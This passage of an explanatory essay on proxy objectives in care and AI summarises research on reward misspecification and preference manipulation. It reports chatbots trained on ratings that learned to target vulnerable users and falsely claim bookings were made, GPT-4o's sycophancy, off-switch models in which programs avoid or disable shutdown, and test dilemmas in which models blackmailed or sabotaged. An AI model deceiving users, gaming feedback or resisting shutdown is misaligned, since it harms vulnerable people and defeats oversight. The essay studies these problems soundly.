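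Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. It would protect Bob, since influencing him increases the system's reward only from the third step. But a system that plans one step ahead will serve clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people distrust its later recommendations. A system that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

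| How the system judges its actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| By the person's preferences at each moment | Changing the preferences can pay |
| By their preferences at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| By their preferences at the start | Lock-in, or a life like Derek's |
| By the preferences they would have had without the system | It can't help them improve on those, and may still push them into a life they dislike |
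| By their preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering how these develop | The system may be able to do very little |
| By their present preferences, one step ahead | Clickbait |
| By one chosen set of preferences, such as those of a better-informed self | Somebody has to choose the set |
| By every set of preferences they could come to have, acting only if none of them would favour inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

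Each of the eight either rewards objectionable influence in at least one example or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends with changing preferences without a theory of how to do it.

The cautious objectives are especially hard to apply in a care home because they compare the system's effect with what would have happened if it had done nothing. An owner can switch off a video recommender, but Ruth lives in the unit, and leaving her alone all day would also change what she wants.

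### Training a chatbot on approval

The examples show that an incentive exists, but training might never produce a model that acts on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it would. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training. It talked with users who sought therapy, tried to book tickets, asked whether to do something risky or raised political questions. Another language model usually played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

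In the therapy conversations, users described urges such as drinking, gambling or stealing. Vulnerable users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged these urges. When every user was vulnerable, harmful replies became common within a few rounds. The researchers then mixed in users who preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while treating everyone else properly. At that rate, an inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

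In most versions, the chatbot had notes describing vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on it, but it could also target them using less obvious clues. In one version with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the only clue was their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red. In another, it could tell users apart only by talking to them, and it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. In a care home, the clue might be that a resident never has visitors.

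A system can change what a person reports without changing what they want, as happened in the booking conversations. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to tell them it had made the booking.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations, although it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language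 did not reveal the harm, as the chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasons before it replied, and it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. It told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take a small hit, after reasoning that this would help him feel worthy and hopeful. Such reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer, and the instructions pressed it hard to justify its goals. Even so, explanations like these would pass if a care program's supervisor checked them only for concern about wellbeing.

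The researchers simulated the users in these experiments and designed the users' ratings to reward manipulation. The results show that models can learn through ordinary training to exploit an incentive to influence users, but they don't show how often real users create such an incentive. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviour, but all the models are small and old by late-2026 standards.

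### An update that users liked

A milder version of this happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because of its *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

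OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the company had also used in training.

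In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But as Bob's case shows, optimising for long-term satisfaction can also reward changing people who will be grateful afterwards. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. OpenAI did promise to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. This promise is probably more useful, because it gives weight to evidence other than approval.

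When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model that October, it added a test for emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the test checks that replies don't break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It grades what the model writes, so it can't show whether users become dependent.

### What flattery does to people

Users tend to reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated its replies 9 per cent higher and trusted it more, but they also became more convinced that they had been right and were 10 per cent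 less willing to repair the relationship. A company that chose between the two chatbots by user approval would pick the sycophantic one despite these effects.

The effects can reach beyond the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. By the end, people in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

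That difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. But a satisfaction score for the chatbot would not show it. Ruth could rate her evening chats with a companion program more and more highly while her daughter's visits came to seem like hard work. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, so giving users a choice of chatbot won't necessarily protect them.

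Other findings from 2026 are more reassuring. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the model answered accurately 81.9 per cent of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, and 8.7 per cent if told to be very sycophantic. In studies with about 400 people, users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. User approval may therefore discourage bluntness without rewarding ever more flattery. They also found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the emails people wrote with the model's help.

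Ordinary sycophancy may not make people more extreme on average. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices on 30 kinds of problem, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, yet people's choices became less polarised on average. But an average can hide the kind of harm Williams and colleagues' chatbot did, which affected only a minority of people.

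Flattery can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who asks a chatbot for evidence about a hypothesis. The chatbot picks examples that fit the hypothesis instead of drawing them from the world. If the person treats them as a fair sample, their confidence rises with each one, although they have learned almost nothing. Ruth's daughter might suspect that her mother has settled in and ask the unit's program how she is doing. If it sends a daily photograph of Ruth smiling, the daughter will soon be sure that she has settled in, however Ruth feels the rest of the time.

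### When "I'm fine" is weak evidence

People also adjust their wishes without any flattery, because they have few options. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such a wish an *adaptive preference*, one that shifts to fit what is available without the person choosing the change. He contrasted this with deliberately learning to want what one can have, as Ruth would if she decided to take up the radio instead of gardening because her knees are bad. If she stops wanting the garden because nobody has taken her there since June, the unit has changed her wishes for her.

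The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise measuring wellbeing by satisfaction. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers but only about 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although Sen thought the widows were probably worse off. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme told them about conditions elsewhere and what they could ask for, they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor.

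The resident mentioned earlier, who stopped asking to go out, may likewise say "I'm fine" and mean it, but this is weak evidence that the resident is contented. Suppose half the residents are unhappy, and 90 per cent of the contented ones say they are fine. Where complaints bring help, perhaps 30 per cent of the unhappy ones also say they are fine, so a resident who says it has a 75 per cent chance of being contented. Where people have given up complaining, perhaps 80 per cent of the unhappy ones say it, and the chance is only 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before the resident said anything.

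Many philosophers find this line of thought dangerous, because it seems to let an expert dismiss anything a poor, old or disabled person says. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, just over half of the people with serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. These people may know more about living with a disability than the outsiders who often assume they have merely lowered their expectations. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that people have good reason to pursue the ones they endorse on reflection. Almost everyone's preferences adapt to some extent, and someone who stops wanting to be a concert pianist at 40 doesn't need anyone to intervene.

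Defenders of the idea can answer that a doubtful report is a reason to offer someone more options, not to overrule them. Nussbaum wanted governments to secure people's opportunities and leave the choice to them, so that a person with plenty of food may still fast. Elster's own account suggests a similar test. If Ruth is free to go to the garden or stay in, a wish to stay in can't simply be the result of having no choice. The unit should therefore unlock the door, offer her an arm and see what she does over a few weeks. If she still prefers her chair, her "I'm fine" deserves much more weight.

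The doubt also applies less to complaints. In the example where residents had given up, someone who says she is not fine has a 67 per cent chance of being unhappy, up from 50. Staff who cite adaptive preferences to dismiss a complaint are therefore misapplying the argument, which mainly casts doubt on reports of being fine.

### Which changes are legitimate?

An objective that banned all influence would also ban much help. Therapy and education are supposed to change people. Some patients in the eating-disorder programme described earlier later accepted that they needed treatment they had first refused.

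A person's ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer nudges her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired but welcomes it once she has some energy. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only the ratings must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might well accept the nudge for Diana.

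Three plausible tests that don't rely on the ratings are whether the person agreed beforehand, whether they endorse the change afterwards, and whether the method would still work if they knew about it.

| Influence | Agreed beforehand? | Endorses it afterwards? | Works in the open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy that a patient asked for | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories for Bob | No | Yes, while they continue | Probably not |
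| Nudges for Diana | Not when tired | Yes, once she has energy | Yes |
| Telling Ruth that considerate people don't call out | No | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Telling Ruth that her dead husband is at work | Possibly, years ago | She can't judge | No |

Requiring prior consent would protect both Bob and Ruth from influence they never asked for. Diana could meet the requirement by telling the trainer on a good day to ignore her on a bad one, but she would then be binding a later self who objects. People also struggle to consent to a change they can't imagine, such as becoming a parent. A strict requirement would let people's past selves veto later changes, which would lead back to lock-in.

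Later endorsement is the weakest of the three on its own, because successful manipulation tends to produce it. Ruth, for example, might come to agree that she was a nuisance. It helps to ask after the influence has stopped, because Bob would then object, but a tired Diana would object too. Endorsement means more when the person knows how the change happened and could still reverse it.

Openness separates Bob's case from Diana's, at least if being open with Bob includes telling him that the theories are false and that the system shows them to raise his ratings. It also counts against the advice to Ruth, which would no longer persuade her if the carer added that her calls were lowering the unit's score. But openness only rules out deception. If staff tell Ruth plainly that they will lock her door whenever she calls out, she knows the method and it still works. So the test must also require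 that she can refuse without being punished.

The last case in the table is harder. Suppose Ruth asks every evening where her husband is, and grieves again each time someone tells her that he died. A carer who says he is at work is deceiving her, and the method would fail if she knew about it. Many people would still find it kinder than the truth. It would help a great deal if Ruth had said, when she was well, what she would want in this situation, though some would think it wrong to lie to her even then. If she hadn't, a carer might avoid both the lie and the renewed grief by asking her to talk about him.

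A unit could turn any of these tests into another score, such as the share of residents who have signed a consent form or who say they are glad of a change. It would then have an incentive to get those signatures and statements by whatever method was easiest. Ruth's answers are more informative when the person asking gains nothing if she says yes.

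## Ways of keeping the person in the objective, and their limits

One remedy is to have someone with no stake in the score ask Ruth what she wants, and researchers and regulators have proposed several others. Each would change something in her unit, but none would make helping her the only way to improve the score. A manager or a program could still find some way to restrict her, persuade her, exclude her or change the record of what she does.

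### Measuring more, and for longer

The obvious remedy is a better measure. Suppose the funder also counts how often Ruth goes somewhere she asked to go, and tests how steady she is on her feet. Sedation would improve the log but worsen both new measures.

The result then depends heavily on how the funder combines the measures. Suppose each runs from 0 to 10. Good care scores 7 for quiet, 6 for outings and 6 for steadiness, while sedation scores 10, 3 and 4. Good care has the higher total, 19 to 17, if all three count equally, but sedation does, 27 to 26, if quiet counts double. If the unit has to score at least 5 on every measure, much as English hospitals had to complete every item on the hip-fracture list, sedation fails whatever the weights. Machine learning researchers also use sets of proxies, but Neth points out that a set can still leave out something nobody knows how to measure.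 For example, Ruth could still be lonely even if she had quiet nights, regular outings and good balance.

The funder could also keep counting people who leave. In the earlier example of a monthly score, the unit could reach 29 points by moving Ruth out and giving her bed to a silent resident. If Ruth's days instead stayed on the unit's record wherever she lived, and she had 20 incident-free days in the new home, the unit would get 20 points minus 1 for the paperwork, or 19, which is less than it would get by doing nothing. But the unit could still turn away applicants who are likely to shout, since they were never on its record. To catch that, the funder would have to compare the people who apply with those admitted, and the manager may be the only person with a list of applicants.

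Monthly scores also tend to miss slow harm, which is a reason to measure outcomes later. Anderson and colleagues want AI developers to contact willing users days or weeks after a conversation and ask how things turned out, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers would at first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train models on the answers only after validating them.

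Training on late outcomes is hard because it isn't clear which reply caused them. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a love interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, but after several weeks of it the person has put off looking honestly at the situation. The paper suggests three ways to train on such effects, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the person live with uncertainty. The second is to train another model to predict, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out. The third is to compare whole conversations by how much people later regretted them.

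Scoring replies on the chosen features or with the predicting model brings back part of the original problem, because a program could learn to write replies that score well without improving anyone's life.

A program that aims at someone's long-term good may also start telling them what to do. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does as asked, a collaborator that thinks things through with them, or a coach that challenges them. A model that disagreed would have to give a brief reason based on the user's own goals or on evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also steer people.

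Anderson and colleagues also discuss the objection that follow-ups would be noisy and could turn into surveillance. They propose collecting as little as possible, and only from people who agree. They add that companies already train on engagement, which may shape people's lives in the long run without anyone checking. That seems a fair reply for most adults, but it helps Ruth less. She may not remember on Thursday which mode she chose on Monday, so someone else would have to choose it and answer the questionnaire for her. If that person works for the unit, the unit controls the score again. Anderson and colleagues propose such a mode but report no trial of one.

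### Changing the measure, or stopping in time

Another remedy is to accept that the measure is flawed and limit how far anyone pursues it. One way is to keep a program close to ordinary practice, but this protects residents only where ordinary practice is good. Neth considers two other ways of limiting it.

The unit could replace its measure whenever the measure starts to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how this could work in their model of calm and free time. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of extra cost. When Ruth has 4 for calm and 2 for free time in the earlier table, a little more spending on free time would bring her four times as much value as the same spending on calm, so the unit should give up some calm. The process ends at the best possible state if the measure always covers the most and the least sensitive features, the unit holds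 everything else constant, and their Compactness condition holds.

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this requires. The unit would have to be able to measure every feature and know how much each one matters to Ruth. It would also have to hold constant the features it isn't currently measuring, which is difficult if it can't observe them.

Neth's second strategy, "chill optimisation", is less demanding because someone has to judge only whether Ruth's life is improving, not how good it is. The unit chooses the best measure it can, pursues it until her life starts getting worse, then stops and looks for a better one. In the same table, a unit that stopped at the right moment would achieve most of the possible gain, while one that noticed the decline only after Ruth had lost a point of free time would leave her no better off than at the start.

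Somebody therefore has to notice the harm in time, and Neth gives several reasons why they may not. It may appear late, as when Ruth's legs weaken over months in a chair. Its cause may also be unclear. If Ruth gets worse because her hip is deteriorating, staff may abandon a good routine, and if a new physiotherapist is helping her, the benefit may hide the harm from a bad routine. Even when everybody can see the decline, the unit may have a legal or institutional reason to continue, such as a three-year contract that pays for quiet nights. When the optimiser is a program, stopping it also depends on the program allowing people to switch it off.

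Still, this is one of the few remedies a unit could adopt right away. It could name someone whose pay doesn't depend on the log, perhaps Ruth's daughter or a visiting nurse, and let that person suspend the target.

### Treating the count as evidence

A new carer told to keep the nights quiet would probably guess that the manager didn't mean "by any means". Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried to give a program the same kind of understanding in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their method treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

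In their example, Alice builds a robot to fetch gold. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for reaching the gold quickly and staying off the grass. The reward doesn't cover lava, because she never thought the robot would meet any. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into it. But "avoid lava" and "ignore lava" would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lawns, so the robot can't infer from the omission which she wants.

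The formal version gives the probability that a designer whose true objective is w* would write down the proxy w:

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true value, judged by w*, of what a robot following w would do in the situations the designer pictured. A large β means the designer is good at choosing rewards. The program then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward which objectives the designer could plausibly have meant.

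Suppose the person who designed Ruth's score pictured a unit with enough carers and ordinary painkillers, but no sedatives. A designer who wanted quiet residents and one who wanted comfortable residents could both have chosen to count quiet nights there. Suppose a sedative then becomes available, worth 29 points if the designer wanted quiet but only 5 if the designer wanted comfort, while finding the cause is worth 27 either way. If a program assigns equal probability to the two purposes, the sedative averages 17 points, so the program finds the cause. If it assigns a 95 per cent probability to quiet, the sedative averages 27.8 points, so the program chooses the sedative. A cautious program that compares the worst cases would still find the cause, because 27 is more than 5, and it could also stop and ask.

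Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this combination of inference and caution in a simulated landscape. The literal robot crossed the lava, while the cautious one went round it. In another test, the readings of two sensors had always matched during design but began to differ, and the cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors detected. Similarly, a program in Ruth's unit might aim for nights that look good both in the log and to a nurse who examines her.

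The method depends on knowing what the designer had in mind. If the designer had seen a unit where half the residents were sedated and still chose to count quiet nights, the program would reasonably infer that sedation was acceptable. The method also recovers the designer's purpose, which may differ from Ruth's. An owner who wants cheap, quiet nights gives the program accurate evidence of that aim.

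### Why a refusal carries information

The program could also learn from Ruth. In an *assistance game*, a program tries to serve a person's objective without knowing exactly what it is, and treats the person's actions as evidence of it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small game of this kind to ask when a program has reason to let someone stop it.

The program has an action in mind, worth U to the person, but isn't sure what U is. It can go ahead, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide. The advantage of proposing is:

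Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If she allows exactly those actions that are good for her, Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the program assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the program is about to enrol Ruth in the exercise class. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the class would do her good (+10) and a 30 per cent chance that it would do her harm (−10). Enrolling her without asking is worth 4 on average. If she refuses exactly when the class would harm her, asking first is worth 7, because she avoids the harm and still gets the benefit. A program whose objective is to benefit her therefore does better when she can refuse.

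But Ruth sometimes makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5, which is still more than the 4 from going ahead. At 30 per cent the two are equal. When the possible benefit and harm are the same size, as here, asking is better than going ahead as long as she is wrong less often than the program would be. A program that assigns its action a 99 per cent chance of being right will ask only if she errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

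So the program can wrongly ignore Ruth if it overestimates how accurately it can predict what is good for her, or if it underestimates her judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate a case where ignoring the person is right with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. Ruth's position is less clear. If the program's model of dementia treats her answers as random, her refusal gives it no information, and it will do whatever it had already planned.

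*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the program's description of the possible objectives is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a mistake in that description can remove the program's reason to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the designers forgot that loud music might frighten someone. The class is then good for Ruth under every objective the program can consider, so the program can only interpret her refusal as a mistake.

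*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a program will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that have information the person lacks. Even when the person reasons perfectly and the program's only goal is to help, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the program to avoid shutdown. For example, a program that has read Ruth's blood tests might act without asking her, because she would be deciding without having seen them. In this model, more communication never makes the pair worse off, but a limited amount can make the program defer to the person less.

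Designers can't solve this simply by making the program doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a program with more doubt than the facts justify is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A night program that woke Ruth to ask about the curtains, the lamp and the blanket would respect her wishes but ruin her sleep. None of these models stops a program from influencing the answer, so it could still persuade Ruth not to refuse.

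### Counting a person's options

A program could instead protect Ruth's ability to do things, without working out which of them she wants. Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They use "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

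They build the measure in steps. For each possible goal g, the program estimates C(g), the chance that Ruth would achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate takes account of her limitations, so a garden door with a catch she can't work adds little. Her individual power, in bits, is:

I = log₂ [ C(g₁)² + C(g₂)² + … ]

Suppose Ruth can always get to the garden, the kitchen, the day room and her own room. Ignoring delay, the sum is 4 and she has 2 bits of power. If staff lock her in her room, the sum is 1 and she has 0 bits. If her own room is always available but staff take her to the other three places only half the times she asks, each of those adds one half squared, or a quarter. The sum is then 1.75, which gives her about 0.8 bits. Squaring makes an unreliable option count for much less than a reliable one.

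The program then combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ [ 2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … ]

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power. Suppose several residents each have a choice between two things, and the program takes away Ruth's. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other resident can outweigh her loss, but large enough gains to two others can. To keep gains to all 19 other residents of her unit from outweighing the loss of her last choice, ξ would have to be at least 4.3. The program also adds up power over time and across uncertain futures, in a way that favours steady power over bursts of it.

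Under this objective, locking Ruth's door would lower the program's score even if she had stopped asking to go out. Heitzig and Potham show that a program pursuing it would avoid overwhelming people with options. In one simple model, it would offer about six choices to a fairly careful chooser and about two to a more erratic one. It would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order, in case they had given it by mistake.

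In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a simulated person stood behind a locked door and wanted to reach a square on the other side. The robot was not told this. Its objective was only to increase the person's power, and in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and got out of the way. This shows that the idea can work, but the world was a small grid with one person, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the idea would work in a care home.

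Heitzig and Potham expect the program to have side effects. It might give people false beliefs about one another if true ones would make cooperation harder. It might gain more power for itself than for the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then lose its help for good. If it calculated that its help was valuable enough, it might also disable the pause button. This reasoning would apply in a care home that relied on the program for its doors, meals and medicines. Heitzig and Potham designed the program to pursue the measure without fully maximising it, in case the measure misses some important part of power, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

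The measure also gives all goals equal weight, so four more television channels could make up for the loss of the garden, though Ruth would be unlikely to agree. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the program could give more weight to goals people seem likely to have, but it would then have to learn what Ruth wants, which is difficult.

Protecting one person's options can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence over what happened in a grid of walls and movable boxes, which the user shared with a bystander. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments, depending on the conditions. This was a side effect of helping the user, since a box pushed out of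 the user's way can end up in the bystander's.

Ruth's program might get her into the garden every morning by booking the only free carer, leaving the man next door in bed. Heitzig and Potham's formula would count his loss if the designers had included him. Yang and colleagues found that a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm, and that the rate of harm depended heavily on the assistant's objective, so designers have some control over that rate.

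### Limits that no score can buy out

All the remedies so far allow trade-offs. If the score gives enough weight to quiet, a large enough gain in quiet can outweigh almost any loss. A limit instead rules out some actions before anyone compares scores. For example, the unit might forbid sedating or confining Ruth for the convenience of staff, moving her without consent, or altering the log.

In the earlier scored example, these rules exclude sedation, confinement, under-recording and the transfer. Of the remaining options, finding the cause scores highest, with 23 points against 20 for doing nothing. Sedation would stay excluded even if each quiet night earned ten times as many points, but that increase would easily outweigh a six-point penalty.

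*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal argument for ranking objectives in this way. It proves that no single reward can make a program meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction across a class of problems where the program can shut itself down or rewrite its own reward. Its solution is to rank several separate rewards, so that the program considers task performance only for actions that meet the higher-ranked safety requirements.

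But people can follow the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose, just as they can with a target. Some American nursing homes falsely diagnosed residents with schizophrenia to get around both the ban on drugging residents for convenience and the pharmacists' reviews. Consent can amount to a worried daughter signing a form, on the day her mother moves in, that allows any medicine the staff consider necessary.

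The list also has to be complete, since without the rule about transfers the unit would score highest by moving Ruth out. A very strict limit can block useful treatment, because almost any treatment carries some small risk of breaking it. A painkiller for Ruth's hip might make her drowsy, so a program that must avoid any chance of sedating her can't give it. If the program may accept a small chance, someone has to decide how small.

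Limits still have an advantage over adding another measure to the score, because to get round a limit, someone usually has to put a false statement on record. An inspector can then ask that person about it, as inspectors did in the American homes. The reviewer is most useful when the home doesn't choose or pay them, and when they visit Ruth as well as reading her file.

### Explaining the purpose

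Rules can't cover every case, so a company might also explain to the program what the rules and the score are for. The explanation in Ruth's unit might read: "We count quiet nights because people often call out when they are in pain or frightened. If a night is quiet because of a drug or a closed door, the quiet doesn't make it better."

The AI company Anthropic took this approach with its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which is used in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does set, partly because a model may draw a broad lesson from a narrow rule. If training taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when that doesn't help them, Claude might learn that it cares more about "covering myself"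 than about the person. A care program that had to offer a wheelchair on every outing might similarly learn that its job is to protect the unit from complaints.

Anthropic keeps a few absolute limits, and says that firm rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. All three conditions seem to apply to sedating someone who can't easily complain. On this reasoning, Ruth's unit should keep its rule against sedation for convenience and explain its purpose.

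Some evidence suggests that explanations help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

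Training on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked just as well with far less text. Most of the benefit depended on having a model rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without this step, misconduct was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

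The better examples may have differed in more than their reasons, since their answers were also more carefully written. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison. They trained models on documents explaining how a model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the explanations they were trained on first.

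These results concern blackmail and sabotage, and nobody has shown that the same training makes a program kinder to someone who shouts at night. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without taking it in. They also found that training on scenarios close to the test can hide a problem. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

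The effects of the explanations survived later rounds of reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but the researchers had concluded that this later training hadn't caused the misconduct. A company that explained the purpose of quiet nights and then rewarded its program for the number of them would be giving it conflicting training, and no one knows which part would affect its behaviour more. The explanation also comes from the company, so if the company thinks a good resident is a quiet one, a program that understands the purpose perfectly will serve Ruth badly.

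### When stopping someone is right

On a freezing January night, Ruth is at the front door in her nightdress. She says she is late for work, although she retired twenty years ago, and she is angry with the carer who won't let her out. Most people would agree that the carer should stop her. A safe remedy has to allow this, but not so easily that the unit could lock her in every night.

Measuring later outcomes supports the carer, because Ruth could die outside. But the same measure might favour keeping her out of the kitchen, where she could fall. Stopping when things get worse is little use here, because by the time anyone saw the harm, it would be too late to undo it.

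In an assistance game, the program would overrule Ruth, much as the car ignores the toddler, because going out would almost certainly hurt her and she is mistaken about the year and possibly the weather. The danger is that the program will also discount her judgement about everything else. Ruth may be wrong about whether she has a job and still be the best authority on whether the music frightens her. A program would need a separate estimate of her reliability for each sort of decision. It should also treat even a mistaken refusal as informative, since she may be restless or want company.

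A program that protects her options would weigh one more option tonight against all those she would lose by dying. Heitzig and Potham expect such a program to withhold the means of self-harm unless it estimates that the person is very unlikely to use them that way. If it gave future options enough weight, it would keep her indoors tonight. It might also stop her going for toast, since a broken hip would limit her options for months. The formula can't determine how much risk she should be free to take.

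A flat ban on restricting anyone against their will would rule out restriction even when someone is in immediate danger. A ban on restricting people *for convenience* avoids this problem, as would an exception for immediate danger, but a unit that wanted to keep Ruth in could abuse the exception by describing every night as dangerous. It would help if each use of the exception ended when the danger did, and if someone outside the unit reviewed it the next day. This would make it easier to distinguish locking the door on one night in January from locking it on thirty nights in June.

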